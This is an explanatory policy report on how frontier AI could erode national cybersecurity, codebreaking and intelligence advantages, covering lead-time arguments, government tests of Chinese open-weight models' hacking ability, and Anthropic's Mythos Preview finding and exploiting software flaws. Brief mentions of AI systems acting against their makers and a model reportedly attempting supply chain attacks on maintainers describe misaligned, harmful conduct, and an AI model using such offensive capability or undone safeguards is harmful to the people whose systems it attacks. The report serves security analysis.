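# Protecting cybersecurity, biosecurity and intelligence advantages against a rival at the AI frontier

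## What a rival could take away, and why speed matters

Much of a state's security depends on its rivals being unable to break into its military networks, read its codes, identify its agents, find its submarines at sea or overwhelm its defences against disease. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them, may let a rival do some of these things. Since 2024, more American and British security writers have therefore argued that once a rival has frontier AI, a state will keep its advantages only if it innovates at least as fast as the rival does. Nearly all the public evidence concerns the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to either side of any rivalry.

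### Where the claim comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and strong version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He compared the effect of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the most capable people, to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, he argued, a lead of one to three years would be worth as much as the coalition's. During a very fast burst of AI progress, "mere months" could be enough. His examples of what such a lead could bring include sensors that find the quietest nuclear submarines and hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces.

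Aschenbrenner also thought China could catch up by stealing the weights of an American model. Weights are the learned numbers, or parameters, that "define a model's behaviour" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), and whoever holds them can run the model. A rival has no need to steal an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and alter.

RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the defence department, brought a more cautious version to Congress. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. The testimony drew on a paper that Mitre had written with Joel Predd a month earlier. It sets out five problems that artificial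 general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above human level across a wide variety of mental tasks, would pose:

- Wonder weapons: a sudden decisive capability, such as a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back through its own networks.
- Systemic shifts: slower changes in the balance of power as militaries take up AI at scale, for example between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
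- Empowered nonexperts: people without training who get step-by-step help towards dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: AI systems that act on their own in the world, perhaps against their makers' intentions.
- Instability: a race in which fear of the other side's progress sets off the conflict that each side wanted to deter.

These problems are hard to address one at a time. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk that June in which Mitre stressed that progress on one could worsen another.

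Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology matters more than being first to invent it, a point drawn from the history of military innovation. Mitre did not say that the United States must innovate as fast as China, and this was the closest point in the testimony. In the spoken version, Mitre added that the government should have plans ready in case "the Chinese get ahead".

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, argued that defence planning has relied on a state's defences developing in step with the new options science gives adversaries. AI, it predicted, will disrupt that. Between 1994 and 2016 the accuracy of protein structure prediction on the hardest cases rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate it would have reached the level of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s,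 but it did so within a few years. Meanwhile work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even a modest change to a nuclear warhead takes about a decade. Generous and colleagues concluded that through "constant innovation" the United States could probably always keep some means of retaliation, at the risk of an arms race. They also conceded that, as far as they knew in November 2025, no AI breakthrough had yet put American military superiority in danger.

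Government cyber agencies already hold that speed matters. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as adversaries do, a position that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces to an April 2026 article by the centre's head, Richard Horne. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI will "almost certainly" be critical to cyber resilience for the coming decade. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

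There is much less agreement outside cybersecurity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses examples from Aschenbrenner and the RAND paper to illustrate the "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can easily disable everyone else's defences. It contrasts this with a "replacement" school, which expects AI to take over much human work without giving any state such a weapon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the more practical objection that a state would still have to turn AGI into power, task by task and at a tolerable cost, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times. In the scenario, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided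 on a crash programme to reach AGI, and participants debated the specific ways American security would suffer if China got there first. The debate should be that specific, because AI would erode different advantages in different ways.

### Three kinds of advantage

Some advantages depend on keeping networks, codes, identities and positions closed or secret. To enter a network, an attacker finds a flaw in its software and builds an exploit, a method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. The most valuable flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the people responsible for fixing the software do not know about. Mitre's million programmers would search for such flaws in parallel and write exploits for them.

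Generous and colleagues roughly estimated what AI could change in codebreaking. Half a dozen mathematicians, at $20,000 a month each, might produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, the problem whose difficulty protects much current encryption. That is about a million dollars for an idea that will probably fail. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At well under a dollar each, these attempts would be worth paying for even if each had only a millionth of the human team's chance of success. The figures are illustrative, not experimental, and more attempts don't help if none can succeed. The method also needs a problem whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is ideal because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors.

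A state can also lose a secret that nobody steals. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), separates social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and hid it for years, until outside researchers discovered it independently and published it. A good enough AI could make similar discoveries. Social secrets can be inferred. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find Americans "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". The paper also describes a scenario, which it declines to forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before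 the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment.

Another kind of advantage is access to the rival's own secrets. Intelligence services rely on the other side's unpatched servers, weak codes and careless habits, and a rival can use AI to fix all of these. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written by the UK's AI Security Institute with the NCSC, lists three uses for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating intruders, and automating the response. Rivals can use AI in the same ways. If Chinese ministries did so with Chinese models, American agencies would lose sources without anyone having attacked the United States, and might notice only that the reports had stopped. Better American defences would not restore those sources. Pruet and colleagues added that military research run inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible"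 to observe from outside, whereas a large human programme can be detected through its hiring, travel and test ranges. They thought AI could shorten the life of a state's own secrets while making its adversary's secrets harder to see.

The remaining kind of advantage is the ability to respond faster than harm spreads. A country with good laboratories and factories can meet an outbreak with a vaccine, drug or test, and a country with good engineers can fix a software flaw before many attackers use it. A rival erodes this advantage by shortening the time available, or by causing more kinds of harm at once than responders can handle. Having the better AI may not help enough. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner thought that using a newer model to design vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one would work "to some extent in some cases". *Increased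 Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cautions that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study that finds attackers currently favoured in biosecurity, though one study is thin support for a general rule.

### Lead time and deployment time

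Specialists usually discuss such contests in terms of the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies and recounts how Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied it to software in 2019. They found that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker, who keeps finding flaws the defender has missed. But a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, and at high levels of investment the defender begins to run out of flaws to find.

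The balance leaves out timing, which two quantities are enough to describe. Lead time is the number of months between one state having a capability and its rival having it too. Deployment time is the number of months a defender needs to build a protection and install it everywhere it is needed. A head start protects only if deployment time is shorter than lead time. If it is longer, the rival can attack some unprotected part of the system for as many months as the difference between the two.

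Suppose, with invented figures, that a state is six months ahead of a rival in finding software flaws. It can patch its office software in two months, with four months to spare. But its power stations and water works run on industrial equipment that takes five years to replace at a steady rate, so after six months it will have replaced only a tenth of it.

| Invented case | Lead time (months) | Deployment time (months) | Protected when the rival catches up | Months of exposure after that |
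|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6 | 2 | all | 0 |
| Industrial equipment | 6 | 60 | 10% | 54 |
| Industrial equipment, lead doubled | 12 | 60 | 20% | 48 |
| Industrial equipment, replaced twice as fast | 6 | 30 | 20% | 24 |

Doubling the lead shortens the exposure by six months, while doubling the speed of replacement shortens it by thirty. The rule "innovate at least as fast" should therefore also account for how quickly a state installs new technology. A state that installs quickly may be safe even if it invents more slowly than its rival, while one that invents faster may still leave its water works open to attack for years. This is Mitre's point about adoption, and it underlies part of the policy dispute. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre) argues that being first to the frontier is not enough, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing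 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors resilience over an all-out race.

Toner's essay contains the closest published idea to the test. Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer grows if governments slow the spread of a capability, or if they see it coming earlier and start work sooner. Much of that work, such as stockpiling protective equipment or teaching utilities what to expect, needs no AI. Toner had terrorists in mind, who must wait for a capability to become cheap. A rival state has its own laboratories, spies and money, so the buffer against it is likely to be shorter and harder to measure. The buffer can even be negative, if the rival gets the capability first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports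 that open-weight models recently lagged closed ones by about four to seven months.

Deployment time is easy to underestimate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a patch protects users only after someone has validated it, rolled it out and got them to adopt it. Because of this delay, giving both sides the same AI can help the attacker more. Suppose each side needs ten weeks to find a flaw, after which the attacker needs two weeks to build an exploit and the defender needs ten to write, test and install a patch. If AI cuts the search to one week for both, the attacker's total falls from twelve weeks to three, while the defender's falls from twenty to eleven. The gap on any single flaw is still eight weeks, but in a year one attacking team can now work through seventeen flaws, while one defending team can work through fewer than five.

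*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this asymmetry formally. The defender's welfare depends on the gap in AI capability between the two sides rather than on absolute capability, so giving defenders a new AI model early opens a gap that protects them. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the formal model's draws. The inputs were estimates elicited from language models, which is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than the percentages.

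### What the test leaves out

Protection does not increase steadily, although the test treats it as if it did, because defenders must secure everything they own while attackers "need only succeed once" (CNAS, 2025). If a network has 500 machines and each has a 99 percent chance of being patched, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are patched is below 1 percent. The last few machines may therefore matter more than the first few hundred, and they tend to be in organisations with old software and few staff.

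This can be overstated, because entering one machine doesn't give an attacker control of a network, and defenders can put delays and obstacles in the way. CNAS itself judged in 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. Andrew Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's CSET in the same year, thought AI could help defenders more than attackers if defenders kept up with the faster discovery of flaws, but he called that advantage "far from guaranteed".

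Protections also go out of date. The new encryption that governments are adopting against future quantum computers may have weaknesses, and Pruet and colleagues worried that AI's growing skill in mathematics could find them. If a rival gains a new way in every year and each repair takes two years, the defender fails the test every time, and the unfinished repairs pile up. A lead can also shrink after the work has begun. Toner raises the case of someone finding a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some losses have no known repair, so there is no deployment time to measure. Generous and colleagues were unsure that any credible modification could protect today's strategic weapons against the weaknesses AI might find, and an agent's identity cannot be made secret again once a rival has worked it out.

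## How long an American lead in hacking ability lasts: the tests of Chinese open-weight models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured several times in 2026 how far Chinese models trail American ones. Testers give a Chinese model a set of tasks, find the American model that did about equally well, and count the months between the two releases. Most of the estimates were between four and eight months. All the Chinese models tested had open weights or were about to, so the lag applies to models that anyone with enough computers can run. The Chinese government may have had the same models sooner.

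### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In April CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a version of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate both pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

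DeepSeek performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI reported a lag of about eight months. But hacking made up only a fifth of the score, and the gap between DeepSeek and newer American models varied a lot by field. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both got 96 percent. On capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to recover a hidden piece of text, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and DeepSeek 32 percent. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from part of the set.

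AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, covers only hacking. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks. The easiest were within reach of a data analyst, and the hardest were meant for people with ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

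The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek did worse than a second-tier American model released seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

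The same DeepSeek model was five, more than seven or about eight months behind, depending on the tasks. These figures are more compatible than they look, because on AISI's short tasks the newsletter Import AI (2026) placed DeepSeek somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and CAISI had also matched it with GPT-5. AISI's headline range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's two results. AISI's internal tests had put open-weight models released between January and September 2025 six to ten months behind. The gap probably narrowed, but the evidence for that comes largely from GLM-5.2.

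### Kimi K3 in July

Both estimates matched Chinese models with American ones from before April 2026, when hacking ability jumped. Until then, no model had completed The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its skill at finding software flaws, completed it in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 soon did so in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI warned that its July figures were not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

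Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was the first real check. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and must turn it into a working exploit, earning partial credit for stages such as crashing the program or reading memory it should not reach. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker make the target run any commands. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but never reached the last stage in 41 tries. The best American models reached it in 20 of 41 on average.

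On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Measured by when an open-weight model first completed the range, the lag was about three months, from April to July. Kimi K3 was well behind on average progress, because the best American models were by then completing the range in six or seven of ten runs. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Kimi K3 sustained long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2, but its research into new flaws produced nothing Irregular could confirm as a working attack.

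The ExploitBench result shows a large difference in ability, but not how many months that difference represents. The difference then grew. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the benchmark by September.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Moonshot also said it had reduced the model's hacking skills, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company did this by cutting hacking data. Moonshot released the weights in November.

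AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares Kimi with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. According to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), both models had the same standard hacking tools, no internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as Moonshot sold it.

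The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with good but ordinary protection, including live antivirus on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in two of ten and averaged step 19. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network, with no passwords and only one deliberately vulnerable website to attack. Kimi completed this version once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

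Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that each successful run cost about $42. An attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success costs about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on the advanced version. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to trick or modify it. Kimi matched Mythos 5 despite whatever data Moonshot removed.

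Neither model got through the third range, Zero Energy, in twelve attempts each. AISI had spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to see whether a model could find a way into a network where nobody had planted one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the safeguards on these models too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If AISI fixed the error before testing Kimi, the comparison somewhat favors OpenAI.

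### What the match with Mythos 5 means for the lag

The lead lasted about four and a half months if counted from the June release of Mythos 5 to the October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who needed the weights to run the model unobserved had to wait until November, or about five months. The starting date is arguable too, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found Mythos 5 only modestly better on hacking benchmarks than Mythos Preview. If Kimi would also have matched Mythos Preview, its October release came about six months after the ability first appeared.

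| Tester | Chinese model | Tasks | American model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life, both versions | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4.5 |

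AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, which seems right. More important, it held across the April jump, so open-weight models reached a much higher level of hacking ability after roughly the same delay as before.

Each lag measures the age of the American ability that a Chinese model has just reached, so the figure of four and a half months doesn't show how far Moonshot is behind the American models of December. Nobody can measure the lag on a newer ability until a Chinese model reaches it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete Zero Energy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a month later, cannot. If the usual lag of four to seven months applies, an open-weight model will complete Zero Energy between January and April 2027. The NCSC, in an assessment that AISI cites, expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier some time in 2027.

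Three successes against two is also a very small difference, and each model had only ten runs. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten, and 3 to 56 percent for two. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40 percent and Kimi's only 20 percent, Kimi would still tie or win more than a fifth of ten-run contests. The average number of steps is better evidence because every run counts towards it, and it was close on both versions of Doing Life. A dozen runs are plenty on Zero Energy, because the interval for no successes in twelve ends at 26 percent and the interval for twelve in twelve starts at 74 percent.

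None of the ranges had human defenders, automatic responses to an intrusion or penalties for setting off alarms. AISI said the Doing Life results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended network. The missing defences matter less for comparing the models, since both had the same easy conditions, although a model that was better at hiding would have got no credit for it. AISI did not test exploit development this time, which was Kimi K3's weakest area in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be far behind there.

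### Disputes over method

DeepSeek's own report showed V4 Pro performing about as well as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. A developer can pick benchmarks that suit its model, and the answers to public ones can end up in the training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that are not public. On one of these, which asks the model to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. But outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two governments in the race. The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI likely had a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis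 showed it roughly constant.

Epoch AI, an independent research group, maintains another index, which combines many benchmarks of general ability. The group reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. Scores for individual models are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score. The index also compares open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons mostly coincide because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies release the weights of some models and Chinese companies keep some models closed.

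A general index can also be badly wrong about hacking ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that in October Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 and GPT-6 Astra 53. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only American model still ahead of Moonshot's. But a few weeks later GPT-6 Astra had completed Zero Energy eleven times, while Kimi had never completed it. Although there are few hacking tests, they should count for much more than any general index when assessing security.

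A more technical complaint is that token limits can stop a model that writes at length before it finishes a task, and some Chinese models do write at length. Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, where the median model used 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. AISI acknowledged in July that its set-up probably understated open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. The limit seems to have made little difference on the short tasks. When AISI raised it twentyfold and used its full set of 96 tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. The limit may have mattered more on the ranges, so the doubled budget in December was a reasonable response.

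The same number of tokens also costs more with some models than with others. In July a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about seventy DeepSeek runs. Seventy attempts could be worth more than one attempt by a better model if DeepSeek failed for varying reasons, but they would not help if it always stalled at the same step.

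The remaining dispute is about unreleased models. CAISI compared publicly released models, and AISI noted that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's best. If American agencies can use a model months before its release, their lead is longer than the tests suggest. Similar early access for Chinese agencies to Chinese developers' models would shorten it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so at least one allied government gets early access to some American models. There is much less public evidence about China, and it does not establish how much of Moonshot's progress came from copying American models.

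### Why published weights matter

A company that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them, pass them on and run the model without monitoring. A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users who have the weights can often undo that training. Users can get Kimi K3.1 Pro to comply with harmful requests without retraining it.

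Publishing a model's weights ends the lead over everyone, including states with no AI industry and criminals without state backing. AISI notes that it also helps defenders, who can run the model privately and adapt it to their own systems. But deployment takes them time, so AISI treats the four to seven months as time for defenders who already have the best closed models to prepare.

Published weights are also a starting point for more training. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, then trained the model further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro by October. Another laboratory with enough chips could have trained the July weights specifically for hacking. A model's hacking score at release is therefore a minimum for what it could score after more training.

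### The compute gap

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but running it costs money. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200s, one of the chips CAISI used to run DeepSeek V4 Pro. Criminals can rent these chips or pay Moonshot by the token. A state that wants to run thousands of hacking agents without any foreign company seeing them needs a large supply of its own chips.

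Chinese developers have had much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, though it calls that figure speculative. This is about sixteen times its estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was released later the same year. Training models and running agents largely require the same kinds of chip, so a country short of chips for one will tend to be short for the other.

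If two states have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that state can search as much software for flaws in one month as the other can in ten. It would therefore keep a lead even if the lag in ability fell to zero, and it could use that lead to repair its own systems first. The extra chips help most with very large tasks, such as checking all the software that a government uses, and much less against an attack on one chosen ministry. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars at most. Once an open-weight model can do the same, even a state with few chips will be able to afford many attempts on the targets it cares about most.

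## Mythos and the classified networks: what automated discovery of flaws puts at risk

The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected companies and agencies. A rival with a similar model could break into American networks it cannot enter now, and could find and repair the flaws through which American agencies spy on it. The risk of break-ins has received most of the attention, largely because of one senator's remark about classified networks.

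### What Anthropic disclosed in April

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a simple method for finding security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to look for a flaw, and let it work unattended. The model read the code, identified places where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and either wrote a report or stopped without one. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy discarded reports of trivial bugs.

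In about a month, this turned up thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic searched OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

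Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Anthropic hired security contractors to review the model's reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89 percent of 198 reports. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some hidden reports so that it could later prove it had them in April.

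### From a flaw to control of a system

Finding a flaw is the first step in an attack. The attacker then has to show that the flaw can be reached, often by making the program crash, and turn the crash into a small, reliable ability, such as reading memory that should be off limits. Specialists call this ability a primitive. By combining a few primitives, the attacker may get past the program's built-in protections and run commands. The attacker may still need to take over the whole machine and move on to the machines that hold the secrets, all without setting off an alarm.

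Earlier models could often find flaws but rarely got much further. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws could trigger them, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the walled-off memory that contains the damage. It gained full control of the target program with 21 of the 41. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, it wrote a working exploit for the intended flaw 157 times, with two hours for each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so 15 times. The testers had switched off some standard protections, so real targets would have been harder.

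In Anthropic's own test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. One Linux exploit, which combined several flaws to take full control of a machine, took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Mythos Preview therefore made it cheap to get from a known flaw to control of one machine, and these middle steps of an attack used to require the scarcest experts.

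AISI's cyber ranges test the next stage of an attack, moving through a network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model averaged 22 of the 32 steps on a range called The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and completed the range in three of ten runs. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

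In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received this version in April, so the first tests had understated what the model could do. The May post also reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, one more than in AISI's first report.

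As in AISI's later tests, nobody defended these networks. The model also started inside them, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

### The test on classified networks

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a much stronger claim on 11 June while arguing that the government should require tests of the most capable models before their release. He said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. The *Economist* quoted the remark, and social media users soon announced that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

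Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an authorised exercise, not a breach, in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be "a mistake to read that literally" and thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim and nobody had named the systems. It took Warner to mean almost every system on which the NSA had tried the model, rather than almost every classified system.

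On 23 June an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it had found flaws in highly sensitive systems, some within hours. The official added that the model had not necessarily exploited them that quickly. The public evidence consists of a senator's account of what a general told him and an anonymous official's account of what was probably the same test.

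Neither Warner nor the official said whether the testers started inside or outside the networks. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so an outsider first needs an insider, an infected device or a careless supplier. If the testers began inside, as on AISI's ranges, the result shows how fast an intruder could spread, not how easily someone in Beijing could get in. It is also unclear whether anyone was defending the networks, and whether they were live or copies. AISI's results make it plausible that Mythos moved quickly through systems whose owners had relied on keeping everyone out.

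American testers also have easier access to sensitive software than a rival does. Many sensitive systems run old, custom-built software that is hard to modernise, and IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) draws attention to how quickly AI can find bugs in it. A rival would usually need a copy of the software to do the same. But classified networks also use widely available software. DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the network's November outage to patching work on PHP, a common program for running websites. Anyone can download PHP and search it for flaws. The outage also shows that repairs can be disruptive, which gives managers of a vital network a reason to delay them.

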